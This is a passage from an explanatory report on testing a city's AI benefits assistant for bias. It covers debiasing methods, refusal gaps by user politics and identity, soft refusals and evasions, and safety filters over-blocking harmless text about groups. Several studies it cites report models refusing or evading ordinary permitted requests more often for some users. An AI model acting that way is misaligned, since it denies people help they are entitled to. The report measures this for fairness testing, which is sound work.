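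Christian and Mazor had more success with what they call self-blinding. The model sends a redacted version of the question to a fresh copy of itself, which has never seen the person's race or gender, and receives the copy's answer. When the researchers supplied the copy's answer to a properly redacted question, both models mostly adopted it. Their final answers were closer to the blinded answers than when they were given no instruction, and no significant bias for or against any group remained.

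The models were less reliable when they had to do the redacting themselves. Even when told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 consulted its copy in only 24% of cases and Qwen in 30%. When told not to discriminate, they almost never consulted their copies. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender outright in its redacted questions, but when it had been told to ignore race and gender, a third of these questions contained gendered pronouns.

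An ordinary program could remove a name from the account profile more dependably. If the city's assistant doesn't need the name, its software can leave it out without a second call to the model. If the assistant needs the name to write a letter, one call could work out the advice without the name, and a second could write the letter. But dialect and other hints about the user's group would remain, and the program shouldn't remove information that should affect the answer, such as a disability.

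Karvonen and Marks instead changed how the model processes race and gender internally. A model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about white people, and used the difference to find a direction associated with race. They did the same for gender. While the model read a résumé, they adjusted its activations at every layer. For one attribute, the adjustment is

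v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

Here v is the original activation, u is the direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups along u. The adjustment moves every candidate's activation to b along u and leaves the rest unchanged.

In the four open models, this reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1 point. It also worked when the only hint of race in the résumé was membership in a college's alumni group, although the researchers had found the direction using other texts. But it lowered Gemma 3 12B's score on a general knowledge test from 73.2% to 69.5% and raised the share of candidates the model accepted in the realistic setting from 54% to 67%. A city that rents a commercial model usually can't use this method because it has no access to the activations.

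### Testing a fix in the deployed prompt

The city should test any fix in the complete prompt it will use for residents' questions, with the usual profile data, retrieved guidance, filters and answer format. A fairness instruction that works in a short test prompt may fail when it is combined with the city's other rules.

The tester should also look at more than the gap. Suppose the city tries two fairness instructions, with these refusal rates.

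| | English name | Somali name | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Current prompt** | 8% | 13% | 5 points |
| **With instruction A** | 8% | 9% | 1 point |
| **With instruction B** | 15% | 16% | 1 point |

Both instructions reduce the gap to 1 point, but instruction B does so by refusing more people in both groups. Even instruction A could do harm that these figures don't measure, for example if the assistant stops mentioning disability payments to disabled residents. A benefits officer should check a sample of the answers for accuracy, including some where the resident's circumstances should affect the answer.

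If the city tries ten instructions on the same 400 questions and keeps the one with the smallest gap, the measured gap will probably be smaller than the true one, because that instruction may have done well partly by chance. The tester should run the chosen instruction again on new questions. Saving the exact prompt with each set of results also helps. If the gap returns after a later edit, the tester can compare the two prompts and check the changed instructions first.

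## Are some users refused more often than others?

Tests of real models show that some refuse one group of users more often than another when both make the same request. The invented city assistant in the running example refuses residents with Somali names more often. In the real models, the clearest differences are between users who state different politics. Differences by race, gender and age are less certain and vary a lot from model to model.

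### A test of 225,000 requests

Li and colleagues ran the first large test in June 2024, on GPT-3.5, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT. They compared liberals and conservatives, men and women, four ethnic groups, three age groups and fans of every National Football League team. GPT-3.5 itself wrote five short biographies for each group. Each conversation opened with one of these biographies, such as that of a Minnesota Vikings fan called Sarah, followed by a request such as "How do people cheat on tests?"

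A request that the model always or never refuses can't reveal a difference between groups. The researchers therefore kept only requests that GPT-3.5 refused for at least one but not all of 22 trial biographies. This left 105 requests: 45 for information that OpenAI's rules restrict, 30 for left-wing political proposals or arguments, and 30 for right-wing ones. They sent each request ten times with each biography. Selecting requests this way makes the test sensitive, but the refusal rates are probably far higher than those people met in ordinary use.

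| | Conservative users | Liberal users |
|---|---|---|
| **Conservative requests refused** | 44% | 76% |
| **Liberal requests refused** | 68% | 40% |

GPT-3.5 refused users about 30 percentage points more often when they asked for something their political opponents would want. For example, it refused to draft a policy to arm all teachers in 37 of 50 attempts by liberals and in none of 50 by conservatives. This would inconvenience a student who has to argue the opposing side in a debate. The user's politics made no significant difference to how often it refused requests for restricted information, such as how to make a fake account look real.

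Refusals also varied with users' demographic details. The model refused Asian American users most often on all three kinds of request. It refused women more often than men when they asked for restricted information or right-wing proposals, and it refused right-wing proposals more often to teenagers than to older users. According to the paper's summary, younger users also had more trouble getting restricted information, but only the group aged 55 to 64 stood out, with fewer refusals. Teenagers and people aged 35 to 44 did not differ significantly.

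Even a user's favourite football team seemed to affect the refusal rate. Fans of the Los Angeles Chargers were refused most often on every kind of request. Compared with Philadelphia Eagles fans, they got 5% more refusals on requests for restricted information, 7% more on right-wing requests and 10% more on left-wing ones.

### Did the group or the biography cause the refusals?

The researchers checked how much refusals varied between two sets of biographies for the same group, using one pair of sets for Black users and one pair for white users. For requests for restricted information, sets for the same group differed significantly. A gap between men and women on those requests could therefore come from the particular biographies GPT-3.5 happened to write.

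GPT-3.5 also wrote all five biographies for each group in a single reply, so, like questions made from one template, they may share quirks and provide less evidence than five independent biographies would. The groups' biographies also differed in other ways. Those of Asian American users always named the country their family came from, and those of women mentioned gender while those of men did not.

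The political result is much harder to attribute to a biography that happened to make the model more cautious. The paired sets showed no significant difference on political requests. More importantly, the gap reversed between left-wing and right-wing requests, whereas a more cautious model would have refused both more often.

The evidence for demographic gaps on political requests is of intermediate strength. The check covered only four sets of biographies, and finding no significant differences among them doesn't prove that another set would give the same result. The evidence for the Chargers result is weaker still. One of the 32 teams had to come last, and the team's three last-place results are not independent because the same five biographies accompanied every kind of request.

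### Does the model guess the user's politics?

Li and colleagues suspected that GPT-3.5 was inferring users' politics from their other traits. To test this, they devised a measure called "guardrail conservatism". For each biography, they listed how often the model refused each request. They correlated this list with the average list for conservatives and with the average list for liberals, then subtracted the second correlation from the first. If a user's list correlated at 0.5 with the conservative average and at 0.7 with the liberal average, the score would be −0.2, meaning that the model treated this user more like a liberal than a conservative. A group's score is the average over its five biographies.

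The scores matched American voting patterns. The model treated older users as more conservative than younger ones, men as more conservative than women, and white users as the most conservative ethnic group and Black users as the most liberal. The Cuban American biography scored −0.05, while the other four Hispanic biographies scored between −0.21 and −0.28. Cuban Americans do lean more Republican than other Hispanic Americans.

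But some biographies gave the model more than a demographic trait. Diego Martinez had the lowest score among the Hispanic and Asian American users, and his biography describes him as a community activist who advocates for immigrant rights, so a model could infer his politics without using his ethnicity. The result for each nationality also comes from only one or two biographies, so the Cuban result could be a coincidence.

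The football biographies are better evidence, since they are mostly about football. The more Republican a team's real fans were, the more the model treated that team's invented fans like conservatives. The correlation was 0.42 (p = 0.02), so the real fans' politics accounts for about 18% of the variation between teams. The model therefore probably draws some inferences from innocuous details, although they explain only a small part of how it treated fans.

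### Playing a role is different from serving a user

Several studies that seem to measure refusals by user identity actually measure refusals by the identity assigned to the model. The prompt "You are a Black man" gives the model a role to play, whereas "I am a Black man" describes the user. A model may refuse the role because it is a machine, or because it has learned to avoid impersonating minorities, and still answer every question from a Black user.

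Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, assigned 162 roles to seven models and asked them questions on subjects from mathematics to social attitudes. Gemma 7B refused 28.7% of the time in the role of a "black person" but only 3.0% in the role of an "african-american person". The two phrases mean nearly the same thing in the United States, so the model was probably reacting to the wording. As a noise baseline, the researchers used 30 versions of the role "helpful assistant". In six of the seven models, refusals varied more between racial roles than between these versions.

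Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, used a third kind of prompt, which asked 16 open models how a particular kind of person would label a text, for example whether a Black person would call it offensive. The person was neither the user nor a role the model was given. They used 15 such descriptions, covering gender, race, religion and disability, in three tasks: judging whether a text was offensive, how polite it was, and whether one sentence followed from another.

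Each of the 15 descriptions had nine wordings, so every text had 135 possible versions. The researchers picked ten of these at random for each text. Each model still received about 127,000 prompts, and every description and wording appeared about equally often. This let the researchers compare the influence of the model, task, description and wording in one experiment.

The model affected refusals most, followed by the task, the person described and the wording. On average, the models refused 14.7% of the prompts about offensiveness, 5.6% of those about politeness and 1.4% of those about logic. Refusals of the offensiveness prompts fell steeply over successive generations of Llama and Qwen but rose in Gemma.

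| Family | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | Llama 2 13B: 87.4% | Llama 3.1 8B: 6.1% |
| Qwen | Qwen1.5 32B: 17.3% | Qwen2.5 32B: 0% |
| Gemma | Gemma 7B: 0.2% | Gemma 2 9B: 13.2% |

The ranking of causes depends on which models the researchers included. A set that ranges from Llama 2 to models that never refuse is bound to show a large effect of the model. A city that has already chosen its model needs to know how much that model's refusals depend on the person. In the Gemma 2 models, the refusal rate on offensiveness and politeness was 9.4% for a Black person and 5.9% for a white person. Across all 16 models, the rate was only 4.3% for a man whose race was unstated. Mentioning any race apparently made some models cautious.

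Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues call these refusals false, but a model that declines to guess what Black people find offensive may be behaving sensibly. In some models, refusals also depended on the answer format. Nearly all of Gemma 2 9B's refusals on offensiveness came when the prompt let it explain itself rather than reply only with a label. A multiple-choice test could therefore miss refusals that chatbot users would see.

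Sharma, Mampally and colleagues (2025) also assigned roles in *Behavioral Coherence*, a study of abortion stigma first released in December 2025 and since revised. They told six models to answer a questionnaire as each of 627 invented women who had had an abortion. Only Llama 3.1 8B refused, sometimes on the grounds that it could not "promote or condone" abortion. GPT-5.4 and the larger Llama 3.1 70B answered for every woman.

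The researchers ran the questionnaire three times. Llama 3.1 8B refused 107 of the women at least once, but only 17 all three times. If every woman had a 9% chance of being refused in each run, the expected number refused at least once would be about 156, and the expected number refused all three times would be less than one. Refusals were therefore concentrated on certain women, although most of the women who were refused got an answer in another run.

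The model refused at least once for 61% of the women who had not finished high school, compared with 4% of those with some college education. The rate was 60% for those aged 15 to 18 and 7% for those aged 19 to 24. These groups overlap, because the researchers allowed at most seven of the 35 teenagers any college education. In some refusals, the stated reason was the woman's age, which is defensible. But the model also refused at least once for 43% of very religious women and 34% of women over 40, which protecting minors can't explain.

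### Do current models still do this?

Tests of whether refusals by 2026 models vary with the user's identity are hard to find. The closest is *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), which mainly examines whether models adopt their users' politics. Each prompt introduced the user with a line such as "I am a Black man in my 40s", gave the user's education and politics, and asked the model a question from a national election survey. The researchers combined five traits into 2,700 user profiles.

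| Model | Conservative users refused | Liberal users refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.5% | 16.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 13.5% | 3.1% |

Stating any political view made Claude Haiku 5.5 more likely to refuse a request. It refused politically neutral users only 11.9% of the time. GPT-6 Luna refused 2.4% of requests, with no large gap between groups. Several open models, including DeepSeek V4 Flash and Mistral Large, refused less than 1%.

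Haiku's refusals differ from those of GPT-3.5, which depended on whether the request fitted the user's politics. In the Haiku study, liberals and conservatives asked the same survey questions. Haiku declined 72% of the questions about abortion, and a developer may well want its model not to rate political statements. That policy would justify refusing all users equally, but not refusing conservatives more often, and the study doesn't establish why Haiku did so.

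A low refusal rate doesn't guarantee equal treatment. GPT-6 Luna answered nearly everyone, but its answers to liberals and conservatives differed by an average of 0.68 points on a five-point scale, with each group getting answers that leaned towards its own side.

A test by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, which Haq and Saldías summarise, is more relevant to the city's questions about rent than survey questions about abortion are. It put short biographies before ordinary questions about science and common misconceptions. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B withheld information more often from users with less education, weaker English or a home outside the United States, and gave them more wrong answers. These models are old, but a similar test on the city's current model would be cheap to run.

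Refusals can also depend on the people a request mentions and the language it is written in. According to *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English but none in Swahili. Most of the refused prompts mentioned race or ethnicity.

### Refusals that don't look like refusals

A model can fail to help without refusing outright, for example by changing the subject, giving a general overview or asking for information it already has. Researchers call these replies soft refusals. Leaving them out of the refusal count can hide a gap between user groups or even reverse it.

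GPT-3.5 gave teenagers the fewest stock refusals, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that", but it often steered them gently to another topic. It also used more stock phrases when users gave no biography, though it did not refuse them more often overall. A keyword search would have wrongly suggested that introducing oneself makes refusals less likely. Li and colleagues avoided this error by having GPT-4o judge whether each reply answered the request.

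A more recent example is Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which initially refused 5.4% of prompts outright in the election survey, with little difference between groups. But even after five more attempts, 41% of the prompts had produced no usable rating, mostly because the model wrote an overview of the issue instead. This happened for 47% of conservative users and 37% of liberal ones. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues left Gemini out of their analysis of users' politics for this reason.

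The most extreme case is Gemma 3 12B, which Haq and Saldías asked to respond to fragments of sentences from Wikipedia. It failed 1,743 times, but only 38 of those failures were outright refusals. Most of the others were evasions, such as a request for "the full prompt". Users who introduced themselves as Black received 630 of these, on about 28% of their requests. The rate averaged about 19% for users who introduced themselves as white or Singaporean, and was only 4% for users who wrote standard English without an introduction. The introduction therefore seems to have caused more evasions than the word "Black" did.

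In the study, requests in African American English led to 116 evasions, slightly more than the 95 for standard English without an introduction, so this dialect reduced evasions only in comparison with users who introduced themselves. Requests in Singlish, an informal English spoken in Singapore, led to just 16.

Gemma often completed the same sentence fragment for one user but not for another. Some replies asking for the full prompt may reflect confusion rather than caution, since asking is a reasonable response to half a sentence. Whatever the reason, a user who has to explain again gets worse service.

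Suppose the refusals in the city's test of 400 questions break down as follows.

| | English name | Somali name |
|---|---|---|
| **Outright refusals** | 24 (6%) | 20 (5%) |
| **Evasions** | 8 (2%) | 32 (8%) |
| **Total** | 32 (8%) | 52 (13%) |

The assistant fails to answer residents with Somali names 5 percentage points more often than other residents. A tester who counted only outright refusals would miss this and conclude that the assistant slightly favours them.

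Partial answers need a different score because a yes-or-no label can't describe them. For example, a reply might say that help with rent exists but leave out the form and the deadline. Before the test, a benefits officer can list the points that a full answer to each question needs, and a scorer who can't see the names can count how many each reply contains. A refusal scores zero, and a vague answer scores between zero and the full number.

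Clarifying questions need more care, because a good assistant should ask about the size of the household if the answer depends on it. The tester can continue each conversation with fixed replies to such questions and compare how many messages residents under each name have to send before they get a full answer.

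## Do safety filters block text about some groups more than others?

A safety filter usually receives the text of a message or reply without the user's name or profile, but people often mention their religion, disability or sexuality when they ask for help. Suppose a resident tells the city's assistant, "My neighbours shout abuse at me because I'm gay. Can I move to another flat?" The filter should let this through, but audits have found that words such as "gay" make commercial filters more likely to block harmless text. These filters also miss a lot of hostile text about gay people, particularly when it contains no slurs.

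### How does a filter turn text into a decision?

The developer of a safety filter writes a list of harms, and the filter judges whether a text fits any of them. Llama Guard 3, a filter from Meta, has 14 categories, including one for hate, which covers text that demeans or dehumanises people because of characteristics such as race. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) describes how four filters judge text. Google's ShieldGemma reads the text with a written policy, and its score is the probability that it would answer "Yes" when asked whether the text breaks the policy. OpenAI's filter returns a separate score for each category, so a high score in one category can be enough to block a message. Llama Guard 3 returns only a verdict and a category, and WildGuard returns a verdict without a category.

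A filter can rank text well and still make bad decisions if its threshold is wrong. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent five million queries to five commercial filters, including Google's Perspective. On a set of mostly implicit hate speech, Perspective scored a random hateful sentence above a random harmless one 83% of the time. But the audit's threshold was too high for this kind of text, so Perspective missed 75% of the hateful sentences while wrongly flagging only 1% of the harmless ones.

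Identity words can raise a filter's score because the hateful text in its training data often names its target. In one hate speech dataset, Hartmann and colleagues found that 85% of the sentences containing neutral words for marginalised groups had been labelled hateful by annotators. A filter that learns from such data may treat the word itself as a sign of hate.

To measure this effect, the researchers replaced words for minorities with words for majority groups in thousands of sentences and compared the scores. Most of the minority words raised the scores, though often only slightly, and words for Latino people tended to lower them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average increase was 0.24 for "gay" and 0.05 for the broader term "LGBTQ+". If a filter blocks text at a threshold of 0.5, an increase of 0.24 would cause it to block a harmless sentence that would otherwise have scored 0.3.

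Dialect can raise the score in a similar way, since earlier research found that features of African American English correlated with hate labels in training data. Hartmann and colleagues read a sample of the filters' false positives and attributed 1% to 7% of each filter's errors to dialect.

### Equal flag rates can hide unequal errors

A tester can easily count how often a filter flags messages about each group, but the count doesn't show whether the flags were correct. In this invented example, the filter flags 10% of the messages about each of two groups.

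| | Harmful messages flagged | Harmless messages flagged | Flag rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Group A** | 82 of 100 | 18 of 900 | 10% | 2% |
| **Group B** | 43 of 50 | 57 of 950 | 10% | 6% |

The filter is three times as likely to block a harmless message about group B as one about group A, but its records list 100 flags for each group, which hides the difference. To find it, people have to read the messages, including those the filter let through, and label them as harmful or harmless. They should do this without knowing the filter's decisions. Unequal flag rates are just as ambiguous, because even an unbiased filter should flag more messages about a group that attracts more hate.

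Even false positive rates need careful reading. Suppose a filter's scores mean the same thing for every group, so that 70% of the texts with a score of 0.7 are harmful, whichever group they mention. The false positive rates can still differ. Chouldechova showed in 2017 that, for any filter,

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

A safety filter's false positive rate, the share of harmless texts it flags, can differ between groups even when its flags are correct about equally often for each. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with two groups in which 50% and 30% of cases are truly positive (for a filter, harmful). At a threshold of 0.5, 73% of flags are correct for the first group and 69% for the second, but the false positive rate is 27% for the first group and 9% for the second.

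A filter could therefore wrongly flag more text about Muslims than about Christians because Muslims receive more abuse, even if the word "Muslim" had no effect on its score. Swapping only the identity word in a harmless sentence, as Hartmann and colleagues did, avoids this problem. More abuse wouldn't explain the gap in the invented table, where group B has the higher false positive rate but fewer harmful messages.

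### Do filters flag web pages about transgender people more often?

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compared seven systems on sentences from a large web crawl. Three were guardrail models for chatbots: Llama Guard 3, MD-Judge and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. The other four were filters that developers use to clean training data: a list of slurs, a list of sexual words and two classifiers for toxic or abusive language.

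Four of the seven safety filters flagged mentions of transgender people 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as mentions of cisgender (non-transgender) people.

| System | Cisgender mentions flagged | Transgender mentions flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 1.8 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 1.5 |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 1.6 |
| List of sexual words | 48.5% | 76.8% | 1.6 |

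The same four systems flagged mentions of women more often than mentions of men. For Llama Guard 3, the rates were 30.1% and 19.4%. The list of slurs flagged mentions of transgender people slightly less often than mentions of cisgender people, and the two classifiers showed little difference.

These rates are far higher than they would be for ordinary text because the comparison between groups included only sentences that at least one of the four training-data filters had flagged. Each guardrail flagged between 1.5% and 4.2% of the 257,210 sentences that none of those filters had flagged.

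This selection also makes the ratios harder to interpret. Suppose a guardrail flags half of the sentences that contain a word from the sexual list and a tenth of the others, regardless of which group they mention. Since the list matched 76.8% of the transgender mentions and 48.5% of the cisgender ones, the guardrail would flag 41% of the transgender mentions and 29% of the cisgender ones, a ratio of 1.4. Most of the measured gap could therefore arise without any reaction to the word "transgender". The matched sentences may have come from pornographic pages, or the list may be catching harmless sentences. Earlier research cited by Stranisci and colleagues found that such lists remove non-pornographic text by sex educators and queer people.

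To check whether the flags were justified, two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged and 88.5% of what the filters flagged. But the researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so these figures probably exaggerate how often flags are wrong in general. The students also disagreed with each other on about 15% of the sentences. The percentages for guardrails and filters cover all groups together, so we can't tell from them whether the flags on transgender mentions were wrong more often than the others.

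The students were also judging whether text belongs in training data, not whether a chatbot should produce it. They wanted to keep some escort advertisements because removing them would make sex workers less visible. The city could reasonably exclude the same advertisements from its assistant's replies.

The study's most extreme result probably reflects a narrow kind of web page. Llama Guard 3 flagged 95.9% of Central American mentions, compared with 26.2% for other regions. Qwen3Guard flagged 98.7% of the Central American mentions. Of the Central American sentences, 99.3% matched the list of sexual words, while only 0.2% matched the list of slurs and 8.1% triggered the toxicity classifier. Sexual advertisements with similar wording, perhaps from a few websites, would produce that pattern. Llama Guard 3 flagged 31.7% of mentions of the neighbouring Caribbean, which is close to the average.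 Stranisci and colleagues treat the Central American result as evidence that the systems erase a marginalised group, and they don't consider whether advertisements explain it. A tester could check this by counting the websites the sentences came from.

### What have audits of commercial filters found?

*Watching the AI Watchdogs* (Achara and Chhabra, January 2025) compared filters from OpenAI, Google and Clarifai, along with Perspective, using online comments about different genders, ethnic groups, disabilities and sexual orientations. At a threshold of 0.5, all four services showed their largest gaps between sexual orientations, and OpenAI's gaps were the largest overall. Raising the threshold to 0.7 made some gaps smaller and others larger.

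In Achara and Chhabra's tests, Google's general moderation service scored as the fairest of the four, with gaps almost as small as those of a filter that flags comments at random. But they mainly measured differences in flag rates, so a filter that flagged everything would also have seemed fair. Hartmann and colleagues, who counted errors, found that Google's service often flagged harmless text. In one test it flagged 385 of 400 sentences about Jewish people. Only half of the 400 were hateful, so it wrongly flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

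In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024) looked only at text that a filter should allow. For each of five systems, they divided each group's false positive rate by the overall rate, so a ratio of 2 means the filter wrongly flags harmless text about the group twice as often as harmless text in general. The systems were Perspective, Google's service, OpenAI's filter, Llama Guard and a moderation prompt for Anthropic's Claude. For most of them, at least one group's ratio was 2 or 3.

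Every system wrongly flagged text about religions other than Christianity more often, even after the researchers adjusted for text length and for other groups mentioned. The systems sometimes did the same to text about majority groups. On a collection made up mostly of film and television summaries, the Claude prompt wrongly flagged about 25% of texts about men, compared with 8% of all texts. The researchers counted a summary as acceptable if the film or episode had an age rating suitable for teenagers. Many of the wrongly flagged summaries described shootings or other violence, so the result for men may be due more to the violence in action films than to the mention of men.

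The reasons for the errors also differed by group. The filters tended to flag harmless text about disability as self-harm, text about sexual orientation as sexual content, and text about non-Christian religions as hate. This matters to the city because a disabled resident may have to describe depression or chronic pain to explain why she needs help. The tester should therefore record which filter category caused each block.

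Perspective, whose developers had studied this problem for years, had the smallest disparities of the five filters. Proebsting and colleagues take this as a sign that other companies could reduce theirs. OpenAI had trained its filter on sentences in which only the identity word changed. This training almost eliminated wrongful flags for most groups in a test with similar sentences, but not for gay or straight people. These audits tested filters from 2024, and Perspective's owner is now retiring it.

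### Can a filter recognise a reclaimed slur?

Members of a group sometimes use a slur for that group with pride or affection, a practice called reclaiming. A filter that reacts to the word alone will block this use along with the hateful one. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) tested seven systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences and found that they gave the same content very different scores. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's filter treated a slur as harmful even in a sentence calling the group "great people", while other systems gave more weight to the positive meaning.

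Real posts are harder to judge because even members of the group disagree about them. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected 300 posts containing the n-word, an anti-gay slur or the word "bitch". They recruited 21 annotators from the Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities to judge posts containing a slur for their own group. Average agreement was 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the anti-gay slur and 0.21 for "bitch", where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. In interviews, annotators linked their views to their upbringing and experience.

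The annotators also said whether a filter should report each post as hate speech, first if the author belonged to the group and then if the author did not. For the n-word, Perspective's scores were closer to the judgments of posts by outsiders. They differed from the share of annotators who would report the post by an average of 0.14 when the annotators imagined an outsider and 0.42 when they imagined a Black author. For "bitch", the scores were slightly closer to the judgments of posts by insiders.

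In November 2026, Chance and Chang used the same posts to test four moderation filters, four general language models and Perspective. Agreement with the annotators' majority verdict ranged from slightly below chance to 0.30 on a similar scale, and was worst for the n-word. Not all of these low scores reflect failures of the filters, because even a good filter can't reliably match the majority verdict when annotators barely agree with each other. But annotator disagreement can't explain why WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. Its developers designed it for requests to chatbots, which may explain part of its failure on social media posts.

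Changing the written policy helped only a little. When Chance and Chang added a line to ShieldGemma's policy saying that reclaimed language is allowed, the filter's average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. The larger fall for reclaimed uses suggests that the line helped slightly to separate the two, though Chance and Chang see no real improvement. Because the score for derogatory uses also fell, the filter would miss more real abuse. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard don't accept this kind of change in the study's setup, so a deployer would have fewer ways to correct them.

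Residents may well quote slurs when they report abuse by a neighbour or landlord, though they will seldom use reclaimed slurs when they ask about housing benefit. Hartmann and colleagues found that commercial filters often flag text that describes or opposes hatred, so the city's tests should include abuse reports that quote slurs.

### Which groups do models protect from hostile requests?

The opposite failure occurs when a guardrail lets through text that attacks a group. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, tested this with 800 templates for hostile requests, such as a request to argue that a group doesn't deserve good education. They inserted the names of 41 groups into each template and sent the resulting prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. The models should have refused every prompt, whichever group it targeted.

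| | More often refused | Less often refused |
|---|---|---|
| **Gender** | Transgender men and women | Other men and women |
| **Nationality** | Mexicans | Americans, Canadians, French people |
| **Religion** | Jews, Muslims | Taoists, atheists, Christians |
| **Sexual orientation** | Varied by model | Heterosexual people |

The models therefore mostly gave more protection to groups that face more discrimination. The exception was gender in GPT-4o, where the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.087). The test ignored the pairing of the requests, so a paired test might have found a difference there.

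Targets that combined two identities were often as protected as the more protected identity alone. For example, adding a transgender identity to a nationality with a low refusal rate usually raised the rate. But when both identities were highly protected, as in "Mexican transgender men", the combined rate typically fell between the rates for each alone.

Khorramrouz and Levy ran each request only once, but the general pattern appeared in all three models and across hundreds of templates, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The one wording change they tested, from "Jews" to "Jewish people", made no significant difference. Their automatic scoring identified full refusals reliably but often did not distinguish full answers from answers that included a warning, so the figures for full refusals are better evidence than those for partial refusals. Newer models have replaced all three and may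 protect different groups.

A model that strongly protects a group from harmful text can also frequently refuse harmless text about it. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open models on both kinds of text. Llama 3.1 8B refused 16% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 12% of those that mentioned Latino people. An earlier Llama model refused to respond to a user who wrote only that they were proud to be Jewish.

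Al Hasan and Biswas also report weaker protection against attacks on disabled people. Their clearest example is the Indian model Airavata, which produced harmful text for 9% of hostile prompts about mental disability, the highest rate for any group in any of the models. Most models had far lower rates. The commercial filters in Hartmann and colleagues' audit also often missed hate against disabled people, which makes the finding more credible.

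A filter can block harmless text about a group and also miss hostile text about it. Hartmann and colleagues found that filters flagged neutral statements containing the word "gay" but missed insults that referred to LGBTQIA+ people indirectly. Changing the threshold would reduce one error but increase the other, so reducing both requires a filter that is better at telling harmless text from hostile text. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between the two kinds of error across 21 models (r = −0.03). On one set of prompts, Qwen2.5 7B refused 0.8% of the harmless ones and produced harmful text for 0.2% of the toxic ones, while Airavata refused 41% of the harmless ones and produced harmful text for 12% of the toxic ones.

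The city's tester therefore needs two sets of messages about each group, one harmless and one hostile, labeled by people who know the city's rules. Some of the harmless messages should quote abuse or describe illness, and some of the hostile ones should contain no slurs. Suppose the filter blocks 6% of harmless messages about disability and lets through 30% of hostile ones. For other topics, the figures are 2% and 10%. No single threshold would fix both gaps, so the city would have to find a better filter or have staff review messages that score close to the threshold.

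## Do chatbots in real use give different answers to different users?

Many bias tests use questions chosen to reveal a difference, so they can't show how often such differences affect people who want help with homework or a cover letter. Two studies that come closer to ordinary use found small average differences. In 2024, OpenAI replayed real ChatGPT requests under different names. In 2026, researchers at Princeton University sent election questions through 160 people's own ChatGPT accounts. Two other studies from 2026 gave models invented profiles and reported gaps that look much larger.

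### Real requests, different names

Eloundou and colleagues describe their study of ChatGPT as the first large fairness evaluation based on real chats. They started with messages that paying users had sent up to January 2024 and removed personal information. A language model sorted the messages into 66 common tasks, such as writing a story, debugging code and giving career advice. This yielded 1.1 million requests. Because these tasks cover only about 30% of what people ask, the researchers also drew a random sample of 100,000 messages of any kind.

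The researchers then sent the requests to OpenAI's models again, each time with a different stored name. The names suggested a man or a woman and, in some comparisons, an Asian, Black, Hispanic or white user. At the time, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats. The researchers replayed only the first message of each conversation, because a different first reply might have led the user to write something else next.

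GPT-4o judged whether giving one reply to a woman and a different reply to a man who made the same request would reinforce a harmful stereotype. In early trials, the researchers told GPT-4o which reply went to which group, and it labeled almost any difference harmful. It often labeled the same pair harmful again when they swapped the groups. They fixed this by hiding the groups and having GPT-4o determine which reply a stereotype would assign to each group.

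### Subtracting chance

Chance alone can produce a pair of replies that looks like a stereotype. One request in the study asked for project ideas for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suppose the model picks each meaning half the time, whatever the user's name. In 25% of pairs, the woman will get teaching projects and the man will get engineering projects. In another 25%, it will be the other way round. The study therefore uses a net rate:

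net rate = share of stereotypical pairs − share of reversed pairs

Here the net rate is 25% − 25%, or zero. If the model instead suggests teaching projects to 60% of women and 40% of men, the stereotypical pairs make up 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, and the reversed pairs 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. The net rate is then 20 percentage points, which equals the difference between 60% and 40%.

The net rate is therefore a directional difference, so opposite biases in different requests could cancel out. That seems to have happened little, because reversed pairs were only about a tenth as common as stereotypical ones across the 66 tasks. A small change in wording can also alter a single result. When the ECE request asked for "some" projects instead of "5", the replies to the two names were equally likely to be about either subject.

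### What the replays found

The study found no significant gap in reply quality. GPT-4o scored GPT-4o mini's replies to the 100,000 random messages on nine criteria, including accuracy, completeness and clarity. The average scores differed by less than 0.1% between men and women and by at most 0.15% between races. This is good evidence that quality doesn't generally drop for some names, but an average over all kinds of chat could hide a problem in a rare kind, such as questions about housing benefit.

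Harmful gender stereotypes were also rare. On random messages, the net rate was below 0.1% for every model. The rate was highest for open-ended tasks, especially story writing, where GPT-3.5 exceeded 2%. The newer models stayed below 1% on every task.

Stereotype rates were also about twice as high when the name was in ChatGPT's memory as when it was in "custom instructions", a profile that users write themselves. OpenAI's software introduces the profile to the model with a note that the profile is irrelevant to 99% of requests. This note may explain the lower rates, but the study didn't test this. A deployer that has to include a name in its system prompt could try a similar note and measure the effect.

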